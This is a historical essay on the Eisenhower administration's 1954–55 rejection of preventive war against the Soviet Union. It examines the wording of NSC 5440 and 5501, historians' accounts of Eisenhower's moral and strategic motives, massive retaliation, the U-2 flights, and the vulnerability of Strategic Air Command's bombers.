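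Radford and the Planning Board therefore disagreed mainly about whether Soviet leaders would still fear general war after atomic plenty. Radford thought they would not, while the Board thought they would as long as American bombers could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. NSC 5422/2, the National Security Council's interim guidelines of August, had already raised the possibility that neither side would gain a decisive military advantage from a nuclear exchange. On that view, it was dangerous for the Soviet Union to close the gap, but the United States did not have to settle its conflict with the Soviet Union before that happened.

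Watson reports that the Joint Strategic Survey Committee read Dulles's written proposals of November as a rejection of paragraph 45 of NSC 162/2, under which the government was to create the conditions for meeting and negotiating away the Soviet threat before atomic plenty. Ridgway disagreed and found Dulles's views consistent with existing policy. The Chiefs as a body took no position.

### The weight of the allies

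Dulles cited the allies in almost every part of his case, which the Chiefs resented. In June they had warned against letting "the lowest common denominator of the coalition" decide how far the United States would go. In November Radford told the Council that the United States had in effect given Britain and France a veto on Indochina. Wilson defended the British and Canadians, saying they were not timid but had not thought it "smart" to join the French in a war that years of bad French policy had made hopeless.

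The United States had practical reasons to listen to its allies. Its bombers relied on bases on allied soil, and an American decision to start a war would have exposed Paris and London to attack first. Dulles called the NATO area the greatest single American asset. The Chiefs placed great hopes on West German rearmament, but the French parliament still had to vote on it.

The administration had evidence of how its allies were likely to react. At Bermuda in December 1953, historians report, Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, that the United States meant to use atomic weapons against military targets if the Communists broke the truce in Korea. The plan alarmed Churchill's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden. The British also objected to a line in Eisenhower's coming speech to the United Nations saying the United States was free to use the atomic bomb, and Eisenhower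 gave the speech without it. Since the British were uneasy about atomic retaliation in a war that the other side would have restarted, they would hardly have supported an atomic attack on a country that had not attacked first.

The allies' influence had limits. According to Lay's summary of existing policy, the United States was to act without its major allies when the advantage clearly outweighed the danger of lasting damage to the alliance, and allied reluctance was not to stop it from using nuclear weapons when its security clearly required them. A White House (1954) memorandum of 8 December records Eisenhower's view that if American troops were to stay in Europe, the United States must keep the freedom to initiate the use of atomic weapons in their defence. Allied objections carried more weight against starting a war, because the allies would have suffered for a wholly American choice.

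The Chiefs never claimed that the United States could do without its allies, and wanted to persuade them that the danger was as urgent as the Chiefs believed. Judging by Bermuda and Indochina, the Chiefs had little chance of persuading them.

### What NSC 5440 ruled out

The Planning Board had sent its draft, NSC 5440, to the National Security Council (1954) on 13 December, eight days before Dulles and Humphrey spoke. The Board consisted of officials from the main departments and agencies. Where they disagreed, they put the disputed words in brackets and named the departments that wanted them. They all agreed on text that had no brackets or dissenting footnote.

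In paragraphs 24 to 26, the Board argued by elimination. It wrote in paragraph 24 that the conflict could end well for the United States in only two ways: the Soviet regime would be overthrown and replaced by one without expansionist aims, or the system would change enough for its leaders to give up expansion in practice. In paragraph 25 it saw mutually accepted agreements and "large-scale military action" as the only means of stopping the growth of Soviet nuclear power and reducing Soviet armed strength. It rejected military action, writing that for the United States to initiate it for this purpose was "not an acceptable course either to the U.S. or its major allies". It concluded in paragraph 26 that American policy would have to influence the conduct of the Communist governments by deterring them, strengthening the free world and encouraging them to change.

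This is close to what Dulles had told the Council on 24 November, except that the question he had left open was now answered. The sentence rejecting military action was not bracketed as disputed, so the members from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs had accepted it. The only disputed words in paragraph 25 were an addition that the State Department, the Treasury, the CIA and the Bureau of the Budget wanted, which said that the United States also had no prospect of significantly reducing "other basic Communist military strength". This would have covered China. Defense, the Chiefs and the agencies for foreign aid and mobilisation did not join them.

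Paragraph 35 dealt with preventive war by name. The table shows what happened to each part of that paragraph in the final paper, NSC 5501, as quoted by Watson.

| Part of paragraph 35 | Support in NSC 5440 | In NSC 5501 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and its allies must rule out preventive war, and also "acts intended to provoke war" | Agreed | Kept |
| They must also forgo actions that others regard as provocative, if these would cost the public support needed to use force later | State Department only | Dropped |
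| Communist rulers who expect an American attack may feel they have to start the war themselves | State Department only | Dropped |
| The United States should make clear, "by word and conduct", that it does not intend to provoke war | State Department only | Kept |
| The allies must show that they will oppose aggression despite the risk of general war, and the United States that it will prevail if war comes | Agreed | Kept |

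Paragraph 35 ruled out "acts intended to provoke war" as well as preventive war. A ban on preventive war alone would have left room for what the Advance Study Group had raised in May, a war that the United States deliberately brought on. If the United States goaded the Soviet Union into firing first, the war would look like Soviet aggression, and American leaders could call their own part in it self-defence.

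Whether a step was ruled out depended on its intention, however. The United States could still take one that carried a high risk of war if it had some purpose other than provoking war. Flights over Soviet territory were allowed on this basis, and so was the treaty with Taiwan, although Dulles reported that the Chinese Communists called such a treaty virtually an act of war. Dulles's imagined ultimatum over Czechoslovakia would have been a hard case, because the message would have been the same whatever the sender intended. An official who hoped Moscow would yield would not have been trying to provoke war, but one who expected a refusal probably would have been.

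The State Department wanted a stricter test, based partly on how an action looked to others. This was sensible, because Soviet leaders could not read American intentions and might strike first if what they saw convinced them that an American attack was coming. The Chiefs had an equally obvious reason to resist, because Moscow could call almost any firm action provocative. The final wording left American officials to judge their own motives.

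Paragraph 35 did not rule out preemption or general war. In paragraph 34 the Board wrote that the United States must be prepared to risk general war or the loss of allied support if the only alternative was to accept Communist aggression.

### From NSC 5501 to 1959

The Chiefs disliked NSC 5440, but Watson's account of their objections does not mention the ban on preventive war. They complained that the draft did not convey the urgency of acting while the United States still had atomic superiority, that it underestimated the chance of armed Communist aggression, and that its plan to encourage better Soviet behaviour would fail without the "dynamic and timely action" they had asked for.

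The Chiefs also distrusted negotiation, which they thought would be fruitless and perhaps hazardous until Moscow showed a basic change of attitude. The State Department wanted the government to use talks actively, if only to expose empty Soviet offers. On 21 December the Council removed both versions and tentatively agreed to keep only one sentence, that the United States should be ready to negotiate whenever this clearly served its security. Eisenhower told the meeting that the free world's public would not keep supporting a government that always said no.

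The Planning Board issued a revised draft, NSC 5440/1, on 28 December. The Council amended it on 5 January 1955, and Eisenhower approved it two days later as NSC 5501. According to Watson, the Council sided with the State Department on most of the disputed points and let the Chiefs record their dissent in footnotes. The ban on preventive war was somewhat narrower than the State Department had wanted. In the opening paragraphs, the State Department and its allies on the Board had wanted the goal to be keeping the Soviet threat within acceptable proportions, while the Defense Department and the Chiefs wanted "ultimately to diminish" it. NSC 5501 used the second phrase, so it adopted the more ambitious goal while ruling out preventive war, the quickest means of reaching it.

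The Council revised the basic policy every year from then on, and the 1956 paper, NSC 5602/1, addressed the use of nuclear weapons more openly. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a page on The President and the Bomb, a site about presidential control of nuclear weapons, reproduces the approved paragraph. That paragraph made it official policy to integrate nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal, and provided for their use in general war, and in smaller operations when the president authorised it. The rejection of preventive war had never included a promise not to use nuclear weapons first once a war had begun.

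In 1959 the National Security Council restated the ban, combining the wording of paragraphs 25 and 35 of NSC 5440. It said that preventive war to reduce "Soviet or Chinese Communist military power" was not acceptable to the United States or its major allies. The mention of China covered what the State Department had tried to include with its bracketed phrase five years earlier. The Council concluded that the United States must reduce the threat by other means, such as a safeguarded arms control agreement. It also described the period as one of "relative nuclear parity". The United States was giving up much less by then than in January 1955, when American officers still believed they could win a preventive war.

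## Was the refusal moral or strategic?

The officials who wrote the ban on preventive war gave hardly any reasons for it, so historians have had to infer Eisenhower's motives from what he said elsewhere. Their conclusions affect how far the refusal can serve as a precedent, because a president who only feared the losses might have attacked if he had expected fewer of them, while one who thought it wrong to start a war would still have refused.

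Eisenhower's motives matter more than his advisers' because he reserved the final decisions for himself. *A New Look for National Security*, a history of his defence policy, gives an example from October 1953. The secretary of defense kept arguing for a Joint Chiefs proposal after Eisenhower had rejected it, and Cutler suggested noting the disagreement in the paper under discussion. Eisenhower refused, saying that the Chiefs were his advisers and that he made the decisions.

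### The press conference of 11 August 1954

Eisenhower gave his fullest public explanation at a news conference in August 1954, when Ray Scherer of NBC told him that people "in high places" were suggesting a preventive war against the Communist world. *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1954) records his reply that he had first heard the term in the early days of Hitler. If it meant anything, he said, it meant "some sort of quick police action" to avoid a far more destructive war later. He argued that nuclear weapons made this impossible because the action itself would leave several cities in ruins, with thousands of people dead or mangled and no transport or sanitation. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said. He added that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

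In terms of the break-even rule, Eisenhower was saying that a war now would bring losses too close to those of a later war. This did not fully answer the advocates. They had never promised a quick police action, and a war that ruined several cities might still prevent one that ruined a hundred. He also left unclear whose cities he meant. He may have meant American cities hit by Soviet retaliation, or Soviet cities, which would be closer to what he had told the officers at Quantico in June about governing a ruined country.

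Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* noticed that Eisenhower had given only military reasons and asked whether he had any others. Eisenhower answered with a story from Arthur Conan Doyle's novel *The White Company* about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that it had thrown him out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but that preventive war was so unthinkable that he saw no use in going further.

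Eisenhower claimed to have moral reasons but thought the military one was enough. The story doesn't show whether he would still have refused without the military reason.

His claim that he would not listen to such proposals was also untrue. Silverstone quotes the notes of the Council meeting of 24 June, seven weeks earlier. Dulles had warned that the allies might not tolerate a tougher policy for long, and Eisenhower said the Council should perhaps return to the "very grave question" of whether to get ready to fight the Soviet Union. He added that he had raised the question more than once before, and never facetiously. That remark makes it harder to believe that he was only testing his advisers.

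Eisenhower had good reasons to sound firmer in public. The allies were nervous, and Soviet leaders who expected an American attack might strike first. Two days later, a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*, reported his answer in a story reproduced in Papers Past's *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*. It opened with his dismissal of the idea as ridiculous, unthinkable and impossible, and covered the moral reasons in one sentence.

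### Killing on that scale

General Ridgway made the moral objection much more directly. According to historians who quote his note on the Advance Study Group's May 1954 briefing, he called the proposal contrary to the founding principles of the United States and thought most Americans would find it abhorrent. The Strategy Bridge's *The Army Looks to the Future* quotes him on preventive war in general. He said nothing could show America's "complete and utter moral bankruptcy" more tragically than deliberately starting one, and that once the country took that step "our civilization would be doomed".

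Ridgway also had a professional reason to object. Eisenhower had promised to cut the defence budget by 30 percent, and according to AUSA's *A Case Study of Politics and U.S. Army Doctrine*, 70 percent of the savings were to come from cutting the number of soldiers. TIME reported that Ridgway and Admiral Carney, the head of the Navy, signed the new defence policy with reservations and then went to the White House to object to its emphasis on air power. The Advance Study Group's war would also have depended on air power, in the form of bombers.

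But Ridgway held to his position long after he left the Army and no longer had its budget to defend. According to American Heritage's *Gen. Ridgway*, he concluded after 38 years as a soldier and 20 as a civilian observer that the United States should "categorically reject" preventive war with nuclear weapons, and that planners must not ignore the moral factor. His protest in 1954 was probably sincere, though it also suited the Army.

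Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian theorists of nuclear strategy, gave a fuller version of the argument in 1959. As Silverstone quotes him, preventive war meant the unprovoked slaughter of millions of mostly innocent people on the "inherently unprovable assumption that our safety requires it". James Burnham, an anti-communist writer, had argued in the 1940s that striking a sudden blow was "morally obligatory" if it would save lives and lead to a better peace.

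Burnham's argument depended on an explicit condition, "if there is to be war in any case", and Brodie argued that nobody could be certain of that. They therefore disagreed about the likelihood of war at least as much as about morals. In a memorandum of September 1953, Eisenhower had also described war as a possible duty to future generations, so his moral reasoning did not always favour refusal.

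### Pearl Harbor and the UN Charter

In December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor without declaring war. Its leaders thought that American rearmament and an oil embargo would make Japan weaker the longer it waited, so this was close to a preventive attack. Americans remembered it as treachery, and after the war American prosecutors tried German and Japanese leaders for waging aggressive war. If the United States had launched a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, it would have done what it had condemned Japan for doing. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1948 that, for Americans, war had to come as a natural catastrophe or "the evil deed of another nation".

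Silverstone notes that advocates of attacking the Soviet Union also drew on the memory of the Second World War, comparing a strike with stopping Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan before they could take the offensive. Eisenhower did not mention Pearl Harbor when the reporters asked him about preventive war, and there is little evidence of how much it influenced him.

The legal objection was clearer. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which the United States ratified in 1945, bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorise force, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed that. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 allows a preemptive strike on a country that is about to attack, but it is very hard to read it as allowing a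 strike on a country that is not. The ban on threats would also have covered the kind of ultimatum that Russell had proposed and Project Control had planned.

Eisenhower valued the UN Charter, but he does not seem to have treated it as a reason against preventive war. On 11 August he was first asked about General Mark Clark, who had criticised the United Nations. Eisenhower defended the organisation and said the only hope was to bring it closer to the "great thoughts" in its charter. Scherer then asked about preventive war, and Eisenhower answered without mentioning the Charter. Asked next about Guatemala, where the CIA had helped to overthrow the elected government in June, he said the American ambassador had done "an excellent job". The coup was also hard to reconcile with the Charter, so respect for international law was probably not what kept him from attacking the Soviet Union.

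### The need for Congress

Eisenhower took seriously Congress's constitutional power to declare war. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he repeated at a news conference about Indochina on 29 April 1954 that the United States would go to war only through constitutional processes, including a declaration by Congress. The same rule would have made a surprise attack on the Soviet Union unworkable, because a public debate would have given Moscow time to scatter its bombers or use them. In his diary for January 1956, he dismissed a secret session of Congress as impossible.

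George Kennan later made the same point more generally. He thought a preventive war would need secrecy, flexibility and quick decisions, and that the American system divided power among too many people to allow them.

A determined president could have found ways round Congress. Truman had sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a declaration of war, and in January 1955 Congress gave Eisenhower advance authority to use force in defence of Taiwan. The constitutional rule restrained a president only if he was willing to follow it, so its influence is harder to separate from Eisenhower's own values. Silverstone was only partly right in 2003 to class the argument about Congress as one of expediency, because a president who saw Congress merely as a threat to secrecy could have left it out of the decision.

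### Damage to American institutions

Some opponents of preventive war worried most about what it would do to the United States. Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war when the United States bombed Hiroshima, said that Americans could not take the opportunity for such a war "without deserting our inheritance". He thought they would be "tragically miscast" as conquerors. Brodie doubted that Americans could agree to such a slaughter and then go back to their normal lives without guilt.

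Eisenhower's version, the fear of a garrison state, was more practical. Stimson and Brodie objected to the kind of people Americans would be if they attacked, while Eisenhower was predicting how their government would change. His fear was a moral concern, but he could weigh it against other harms, and in the September memorandum it even became a reason to consider an attack.

### The historians' explanations

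Silverstone has changed his mind about how much a norm against preventive war mattered. In his 2003 paper he wrote that Eisenhower, unlike Truman, never showed instinctive moral distaste for the idea. He gave three reasons for the refusal, none of them based on a norm: Soviet retaliation would kill millions of Americans, nobody knew what to do with the world after such a war, and Congress could not declare war in secret.

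Silverstone (2007), in *Preventive War and American Democracy*, put much more weight on moral beliefs, which he thought American politicians and citizens had shared for decades after 1945. Silverstone (2009), in *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the "Preemption Doctrine"*, traced the norm against preventive war to the years after the First World War, when people came to see such wars as a form of aggression. He argued that the norm had a "potent restraining effect" on American leaders facing the rise of the Soviet Union and Communist China. George Quester reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Monopoly*.

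Scholars who attribute the refusal to the cost of war and doubts about its military success usually start from Trachtenberg's work and Buhite and Hamel's article "War for Peace" (1990). But Silverstone reads both as combining practical and moral reasons, so they differ from his own later view mainly in emphasis.

The political scientist Dale Copeland gives norms a smaller role. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that a dominant state is most likely to start a major war when it expects a deep and unavoidable decline. On this theory, the United States could refuse preventive war in 1954 because it was losing its nuclear advantage but still had by far the stronger economy.

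Robert Bowie and Richard Immerman give more weight to Eisenhower himself in *Waging Peace* (1998). They argue that his values and beliefs shaped his decisions, together with the advice and debate he heard in the Council. Bowie ran the State Department's policy planning at the time, so he knew the debates at first hand but was also judging a policy he had helped to make.

Campbell Craig's *Destroying the Village* (1998) mainly covers Eisenhower's later years in office. Craig argues that Eisenhower became determined to avoid thermonuclear war altogether, and removed the options for fighting a smaller war so that his advisers would back away from any war with the Soviet Union. If Craig is right, preventive war was only one of the wars Eisenhower meant to avoid.

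### Checking the explanations against the record

If Eisenhower refused because of a norm against preventive war, he should have objected to it in private as well as in public, even when he expected to win with few losses. The size of the Soviet arsenal should have made little difference. If he refused because of the losses he expected, he should have been more open to the idea while Soviet forces were small and more firmly opposed as they grew.

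| Date | Setting | What Eisenhower said or did |
|---|---|---|
| July 1953 | Private, to the Solarium teams | Doubted that winning a global war would be worth it |
| September 1953 | Private, to Dulles | Wrote that starting a war might become a duty |
| Some months later | Private, as Churchill reported it | Said that acting before the Soviet Union had as many bombs as America "ought to be considered" |
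| June 1954 | Private, in the Council | Asked whether to get ready to fight |
| August 1954 | Public | Called preventive war impossible |
| January 1955 | Secret policy paper | Approved the ban |
| Early 1955 | Private, to Dulles | Refused to attack China first |
| March 1955 | Public | Said that any action starting a war would have to come from the other side |
| January 1956 | Private, in his diary | Thought a surprise attack would reduce American losses, but rejected it |

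Eisenhower's private statements up to June 1954 show that no moral norm was strong enough to keep him from considering preventive war at all. He raised the idea more than once with the officials who would have helped him start such a war. He was also more open to it in 1953 than in 1955, which fits the strategic explanation.

But the hardening is less clear than it looks. Between June and August 1954, Eisenhower went from raising the question of preventive war to calling the idea ridiculous. Soviet forces cannot have changed much in those seven weeks, but his audience had changed. He had also expressed his doubts about victory in July 1953, before the Soviet thermonuclear test, and became more interested in preventive war after the test.

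An advocate of the cost explanation could reasonably reply that the test made the American lead look shorter, and so made an early strike more urgent for a time. But if so, growing Soviet strength could have made Eisenhower either more or less willing to attack. The explanation then fits almost any sequence of statements, so the dates do little to confirm it.

The likely damage from a war was also open to dispute. Silverstone wrote in 2003 that by 1954 it was clear the United States could not prevent a devastating Soviet response. But Radford told the Council in November 1954 that the Chiefs could still guarantee success in any war. Eisenhower had to decide whose forecast to believe, and his values may have influenced that choice.

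In March 1955 Eisenhower took the same position as in August, although he thought the West was still ahead. He told reporters that the West had long enjoyed a "great lead" in atomic and hydrogen weapons, according to Past Daily's *Eisenhower Holds a Press Conference*. But this was another public statement, and any government would say the same.

The diary entry of January 1956 is better evidence for a norm. It was private, and in it Eisenhower accepted that striking first, after warning of a Soviet attack, would reduce American losses. A president who cared only about losses would have wanted to find a way to strike first. Eisenhower objected because of American tradition as well as the difficulty with Congress. But no Soviet attack was expected at the time, so he did not have to act on this view.

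### Was victory ever cheap?

The years of the American monopoly might seem a better test of motive, since the Soviet Union then had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons, but the United States did not attack the Soviet program.

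The United States also lacked the means for a preventive war. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that no bombs were ready for immediate use, and by July the country had 13. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the secretary of defense and General Vandenberg recommended that Truman consider a war plan that needed about 100 bombs. The country had 50 bombs and 32 bombers to carry them. Silverstone concludes that these shortages kept the country's moral limits from ever being tested.

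Truman's conduct is some evidence that a norm against preventive war mattered. He spent a great deal of time on plans for international control of atomic energy and never ordered a crash programme to build the force that a preventive war would have needed. But he also expected American superiority to last for years, so he may have seen no need to hurry.

A large majority of Americans opposed an attack even while the United States was ahead. In late August 1954, Gallup asked whether the country should go to war with Russia "now while we still have the advantage" in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 76 percent disagreed while 13 percent agreed. In October, 64 percent told Gallup that a major war was bound to come sooner or later, so many people must have expected a war without wanting to start it. Gallup did not ask people why they opposed an attack.

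A later survey suggests that public objections to preventive war can depend on the threat. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) summarises a national poll that Silverstone ran in November 2003. As a general principle, 76 percent agreed that the United States should not attack countries that posed no imminent threat. But when asked about using force against Iran if it was suspected of developing nuclear weapons, 47 percent were in favour and 43 percent against. The 1954 question had also named an enemy and its weapons, yet support was only 13 percent. The questions were asked half a century apart, but one likely reason for the difference is that the Soviet Union, unlike Iran, could have bombed American cities in return.

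### China in early 1955

China is the best test of whether Eisenhower would refuse to start a war against a much weaker opponent. In early 1955, it had no nuclear weapons and was threatening islands off its coast held by the Chinese Nationalists. According to Silverstone's 2009 paper, Eisenhower's top military advisers and Dulles repeatedly asked him to approve preventive attacks on military facilities in southern China. He refused, telling Dulles that it was often necessary to accept "heavy liabilities from a purely military standpoint" to avoid being "an aggressor and the initiator of war".

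This is close to what the norm explanation predicts. Eisenhower was speaking privately to an official who wanted the attacks, and he admitted that refusing had a military disadvantage. Rauch, in *Learning From Ike*, calls him a "cold-blooded realist" who made clear that he was willing in theory to use nuclear weapons. Over China, he objected to starting the war.

There are strategic explanations too. China was allied with the Soviet Union, so attacking China might have led to the general war Eisenhower wanted to avoid. He may also have been thinking less about whether aggression was wrong than about how other countries would treat an aggressor.

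Dulles had called preventive war against the Soviet Union "unthinkable" in the 1940s. He also wrote that no man should "arrogate to himself the power to decide" that mankind would benefit from the killing of tens of millions of people. Yet he was willing to attack China first. His moral objection was to the scale of the killing and did not cover a limited attack on military targets, whereas Eisenhower told Dulles that he objected even to a small attack.

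### Why the reasons are hard to separate

The scale of the killing was both a moral and a strategic reason to refuse. Killing tens of millions of people would have been a terrible wrong, and it would have made it harder to end the war and govern the Soviet Union afterwards. In the Carnegie Council talk *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone argued that most preventive wars have created the danger they were meant to remove, because they leave behind hostility and a desire for revenge. A strike on airfields alone would have weakened both the moral objection and some of the practical ones.

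Other people's morals also gave Eisenhower practical reasons to avoid preventive war. American bombers needed British bases, and the British did not want to take part in aggression. Silverstone adds that American leaders feared other states would start their own wars in the name of self-defence if the United States did so first. Even a president with no scruples would have had to consider these risks.

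Eisenhower said in August 1954 that the destruction a preventive war would cause was reason enough to refuse one. His earlier private questions show that no norm had settled the matter for him in advance. His remarks to Dulles about China and his diary suggest that he also disliked the idea of starting a war, even when an attack offered a military advantage.

Eisenhower never faced a case that fully separated these reasons, such as a chance to disarm the Soviet Union with few deaths and little risk of retaliation. His refusal over China suggests that he would have hesitated even then, but his question to the Council in June 1954 makes it hard to be sure he would have refused.

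## What policy replaced prevention, and what came of it?

Having decided not to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, Eisenhower needed a policy that would still work after it did. He chose to keep a nuclear force that would make any Soviet attack suicidal and that the United States could afford for decades, and to wait for the Soviet system to change. The administration called its defence programme the New Look. Its best-known element was massive retaliation, the threat to answer Communist aggression with nuclear attacks on the aggressor's territory.

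The ban on preventive war still left Eisenhower free to strike first if he thought a Soviet attack was coming, to let commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him in some emergencies, and to threaten China. Soviet leaders had to judge his intentions partly from his preparations for such actions, which looked much like preparations for preventive war.

### Strength without a deadline

Truman's planners had aimed to be ready by a year of greatest danger, which NSC 68 put at 1954. Eisenhower did not believe any one year would be more dangerous than the rest, so he asked for forces the country could afford indefinitely. His administration planned to live with atomic plenty instead of treating its arrival as a deadline.

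The reasoning was partly economic. NSC 162/2 (National Security Council, 1953) described a sound economy as part of the country's defence, so a threat to growth also endangered security. Nuclear bombers cost less than an army large enough to match the Soviet one, so the administration cut the Army and Navy and relied more on the Strategic Air Command. NSC 162/2 emphasised "massive retaliatory damage by offensive striking power" (quoted in MDWiki, *NSC 162/2*).

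Eisenhower also doubted that he could send armies overseas in a nuclear war. *Diary Entry by the President's Press Secretary (Hagerty)* records that Eisenhower often said in private that he could not have invaded France as he did in 1944 if the Germans had had the atomic bomb, because it would have destroyed the ships and troops in the ports.

Dulles announced massive retaliation in a speech in January 1954. He explained the origin of the idea at a 1958 meeting of State and Defense Department leaders, according to a record published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. He said that the West could not match Soviet manpower, and that former president Herbert Hoover wanted to withdraw to a "fortress America". He described massive retaliation as a middle course, because the bombers that protected the United States could also protect many other countries.

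The threat of retaliation worked only if the bombers could survive a surprise attack. In NSC 5440, the National Security Council's Planning Board expected that the United States could do at least as much damage as it suffered, even once both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons, if it protected its retaliatory force.

Allies supplied bases and most of the troops in Europe. The Board also wanted covert action against Communist parties. Where a Communist seizure of power was imminent, it wanted "all feasible political, economic, and covert measures", with military action if necessary. The CIA had already helped to overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Covert operations never seriously threatened Soviet control of Eastern Europe. When Hungarians rose against their government in 1956, the Soviet army crushed them and the United States did not intervene.

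### Open Skies and the U-2

Eisenhower also tried to make surprise attack harder for both sides. At the Geneva summit in July 1955 he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The proposal, which became known as Open Skies, would have made it difficult for either side to gather its bombers unseen. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. He also had a military reason to refuse, because secrecy about their location was one of his bombers' main protections.

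A year later Eisenhower began photographing the Soviet Union without permission. The U-2 spy plane flew too high for Soviet fighters, and its pictures helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force had feared, which made waiting easier to defend. They also filled some gaps in Strategic Air Command's knowledge of Soviet airfields, and those gaps had been among the strongest military objections to a first strike. A Soviet officer tracking a U-2 on radar could not tell whether its photographs would calm the Americans or help them choose targets. In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and the summit planned for that month in Paris collapsed.

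Arms control brought few results while Eisenhower was in office. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty and resumed in 1961. In the 1959 version of its basic policy, the National Security Council still named a safeguarded agreement with Moscow as a way to reduce the threat without war. It also directed that weapons research continue as fast as possible during any pause in testing.

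### Would anyone believe the threat?

By 1958 Dulles had begun to doubt massive retaliation. He told the Defense Department's leaders that it had worked for eight years but that its usefulness would shrink as the consequences of carrying it out became "so appalling". He said a nuclear exchange might now make the northern hemisphere uninhabitable, and that allies were starting to think the United States would not destroy itself over a limited Soviet attack. He thought Washington could hold the NATO governments to the policy for a year or two, "but not much longer than that".

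General Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the United States could not save a country such as Turkey without the nuclear threat, and that moving away from it might lose the alliance. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that the Soviet Union had many nuclear weapons and more soldiers, so a local defence using small nuclear weapons would leave the West as outmatched as before. He added that Eisenhower had repeatedly said he would authorise nuclear weapons when national security required them.

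Dulles answered that a president may not do what he expects to do. He judged that no president would order the bombing of the Soviet Union in response to an unclear or partial attack in Europe. Twining and Quarles had shown that the alternatives were also poor, but they had not answered this point. Massive retaliation was a convincing reply to an all-out attack but much less convincing as a reply to a small one, which is where the Joint Chiefs had expected trouble in 1954.

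### Could the bombers get off the ground?

The force itself had a more basic weakness. In 1957 a committee under Rowan Gaither, which Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, also examined the safety of SAC's bombers. Robert Sprague, an industrialist who helped direct the study, described visiting SAC's headquarters in Nebraska that September in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). General LeMay showed him a map of about 30 bases with the time each had needed to launch its aircraft in a recent exercise. Sprague concluded that if the first warning came when Soviet bombers crossed the radar line in Canada, no American bomber would get away in time.

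According to Sprague, LeMay said he was not worried. He took Sprague into another room, where machines were printing messages from SAC aircraft flying around the Soviet Union and in some cases over it. LeMay said he would learn from these flights if the Soviets were massing their bombers, and would then destroy them "before they get off the ground". Sprague objected that this was not national policy. "No it's not national policy, but it's my policy," LeMay replied.

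Sprague's account of this exchange calls for caution because nobody else heard it and he was recalling it 29 years later. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist on the same visit, remembered LeMay saying that his job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. In that version, the decision stayed with Eisenhower. Sprague thought Wiesner might have heard a different remark at another time.

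LeMay had also handed SAC to General Thomas Power that summer to become the Air Force's vice chief of staff, so if Sprague's date is right, LeMay no longer commanded the bombers he was talking about. Sprague also wrongly recalled that within a week of the committee's report SAC had a third of its aircraft in the air around the clock. In a letter that autumn, Power described a more modest goal that he had yet to reach, which was to have a third of the force on alert and able to take off within fifteen minutes.

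But the story fits what LeMay had been saying for years. In 1954 he told officers that the United States would strike first if pushed far enough into a corner. In 1955 he hoped the United Nations would redefine aggression so that some enemy actions short of war would justify an attack on the enemy's bombers. At that point he still seems to have wanted the rule changed, whereas Sprague heard him say he would ignore it.

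Sprague was alarmed by SAC's weakness and relieved that LeMay would not wait to be hit. He kept the remark to himself but reported the weakness. At a lunch on 6 November, the secretary of the Air Force insisted that at least 168 bombers would survive a surprise attack. Sprague said those aircraft would have skeleton crews, too little fuel and no bombs, and LeMay confirmed it. The next day Sprague explained the problem to Eisenhower and the service chiefs in private, and nobody said a word. Within nine months, by his account, more than 168 bombers could take off within the radar warning time.

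Eisenhower ignored most of the committee's other advice, which included a large increase in military spending. The committee relied on Air Force estimates of hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles, or more. In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four ready to fire.

### Striking on warning

LeMay reportedly planned for a preemptive strike. Officially, the decision belonged to the president, and the government avoided ruling such a strike out. According to Time's *The First Blow?*, Neil McElroy, defense secretary from 1957 to 1959, told a House committee that the United States "will not attack first". Asked whether this policy was tenable in an emergency, he admitted that it would help an attacker in the missile age and said that whether it would always hold "could be something else".

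SAC wanted to be ready to win however a war began. The historian Marc Clodfelter quotes LeMay telling his commanders in January 1956 that the Air Force must make sure of victory "no matter how it starts or how hollow the victory might be".

A preemptive strike required much the same preparation as a preventive one. For either, the Air Force had to know which airfields held Soviet bombers, keep its own bombers and tankers ready near the Soviet Union, and reach the targets before the enemy took off. The difference was whether the president believed a Soviet attack was imminent when he gave the order, so Soviet intelligence could not tell from photographs of the preparations which kind of strike the United States intended.

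Both sides faced this danger, which the economist Thomas Schelling later called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a country would lose 100 points if its enemy struck first, 40 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither attacked. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × p points and striking loses 40 points, so the country does better by striking if p is above 0.40. If each side knows that the other is making this calculation, each has reason to raise its own estimate of p.

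If the bombers are protected so that most would survive a first strike, attacking first saves much less, and the loss from it might be 90 instead of 40. A leader would then need to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming to justify striking first. SAC's ability to get its bombers into the air therefore mattered for preventing war as well as for fighting one. But bombers on fifteen-minute alert are also ready to attack, so Power's remedy for American fears could also make the Soviets more afraid.

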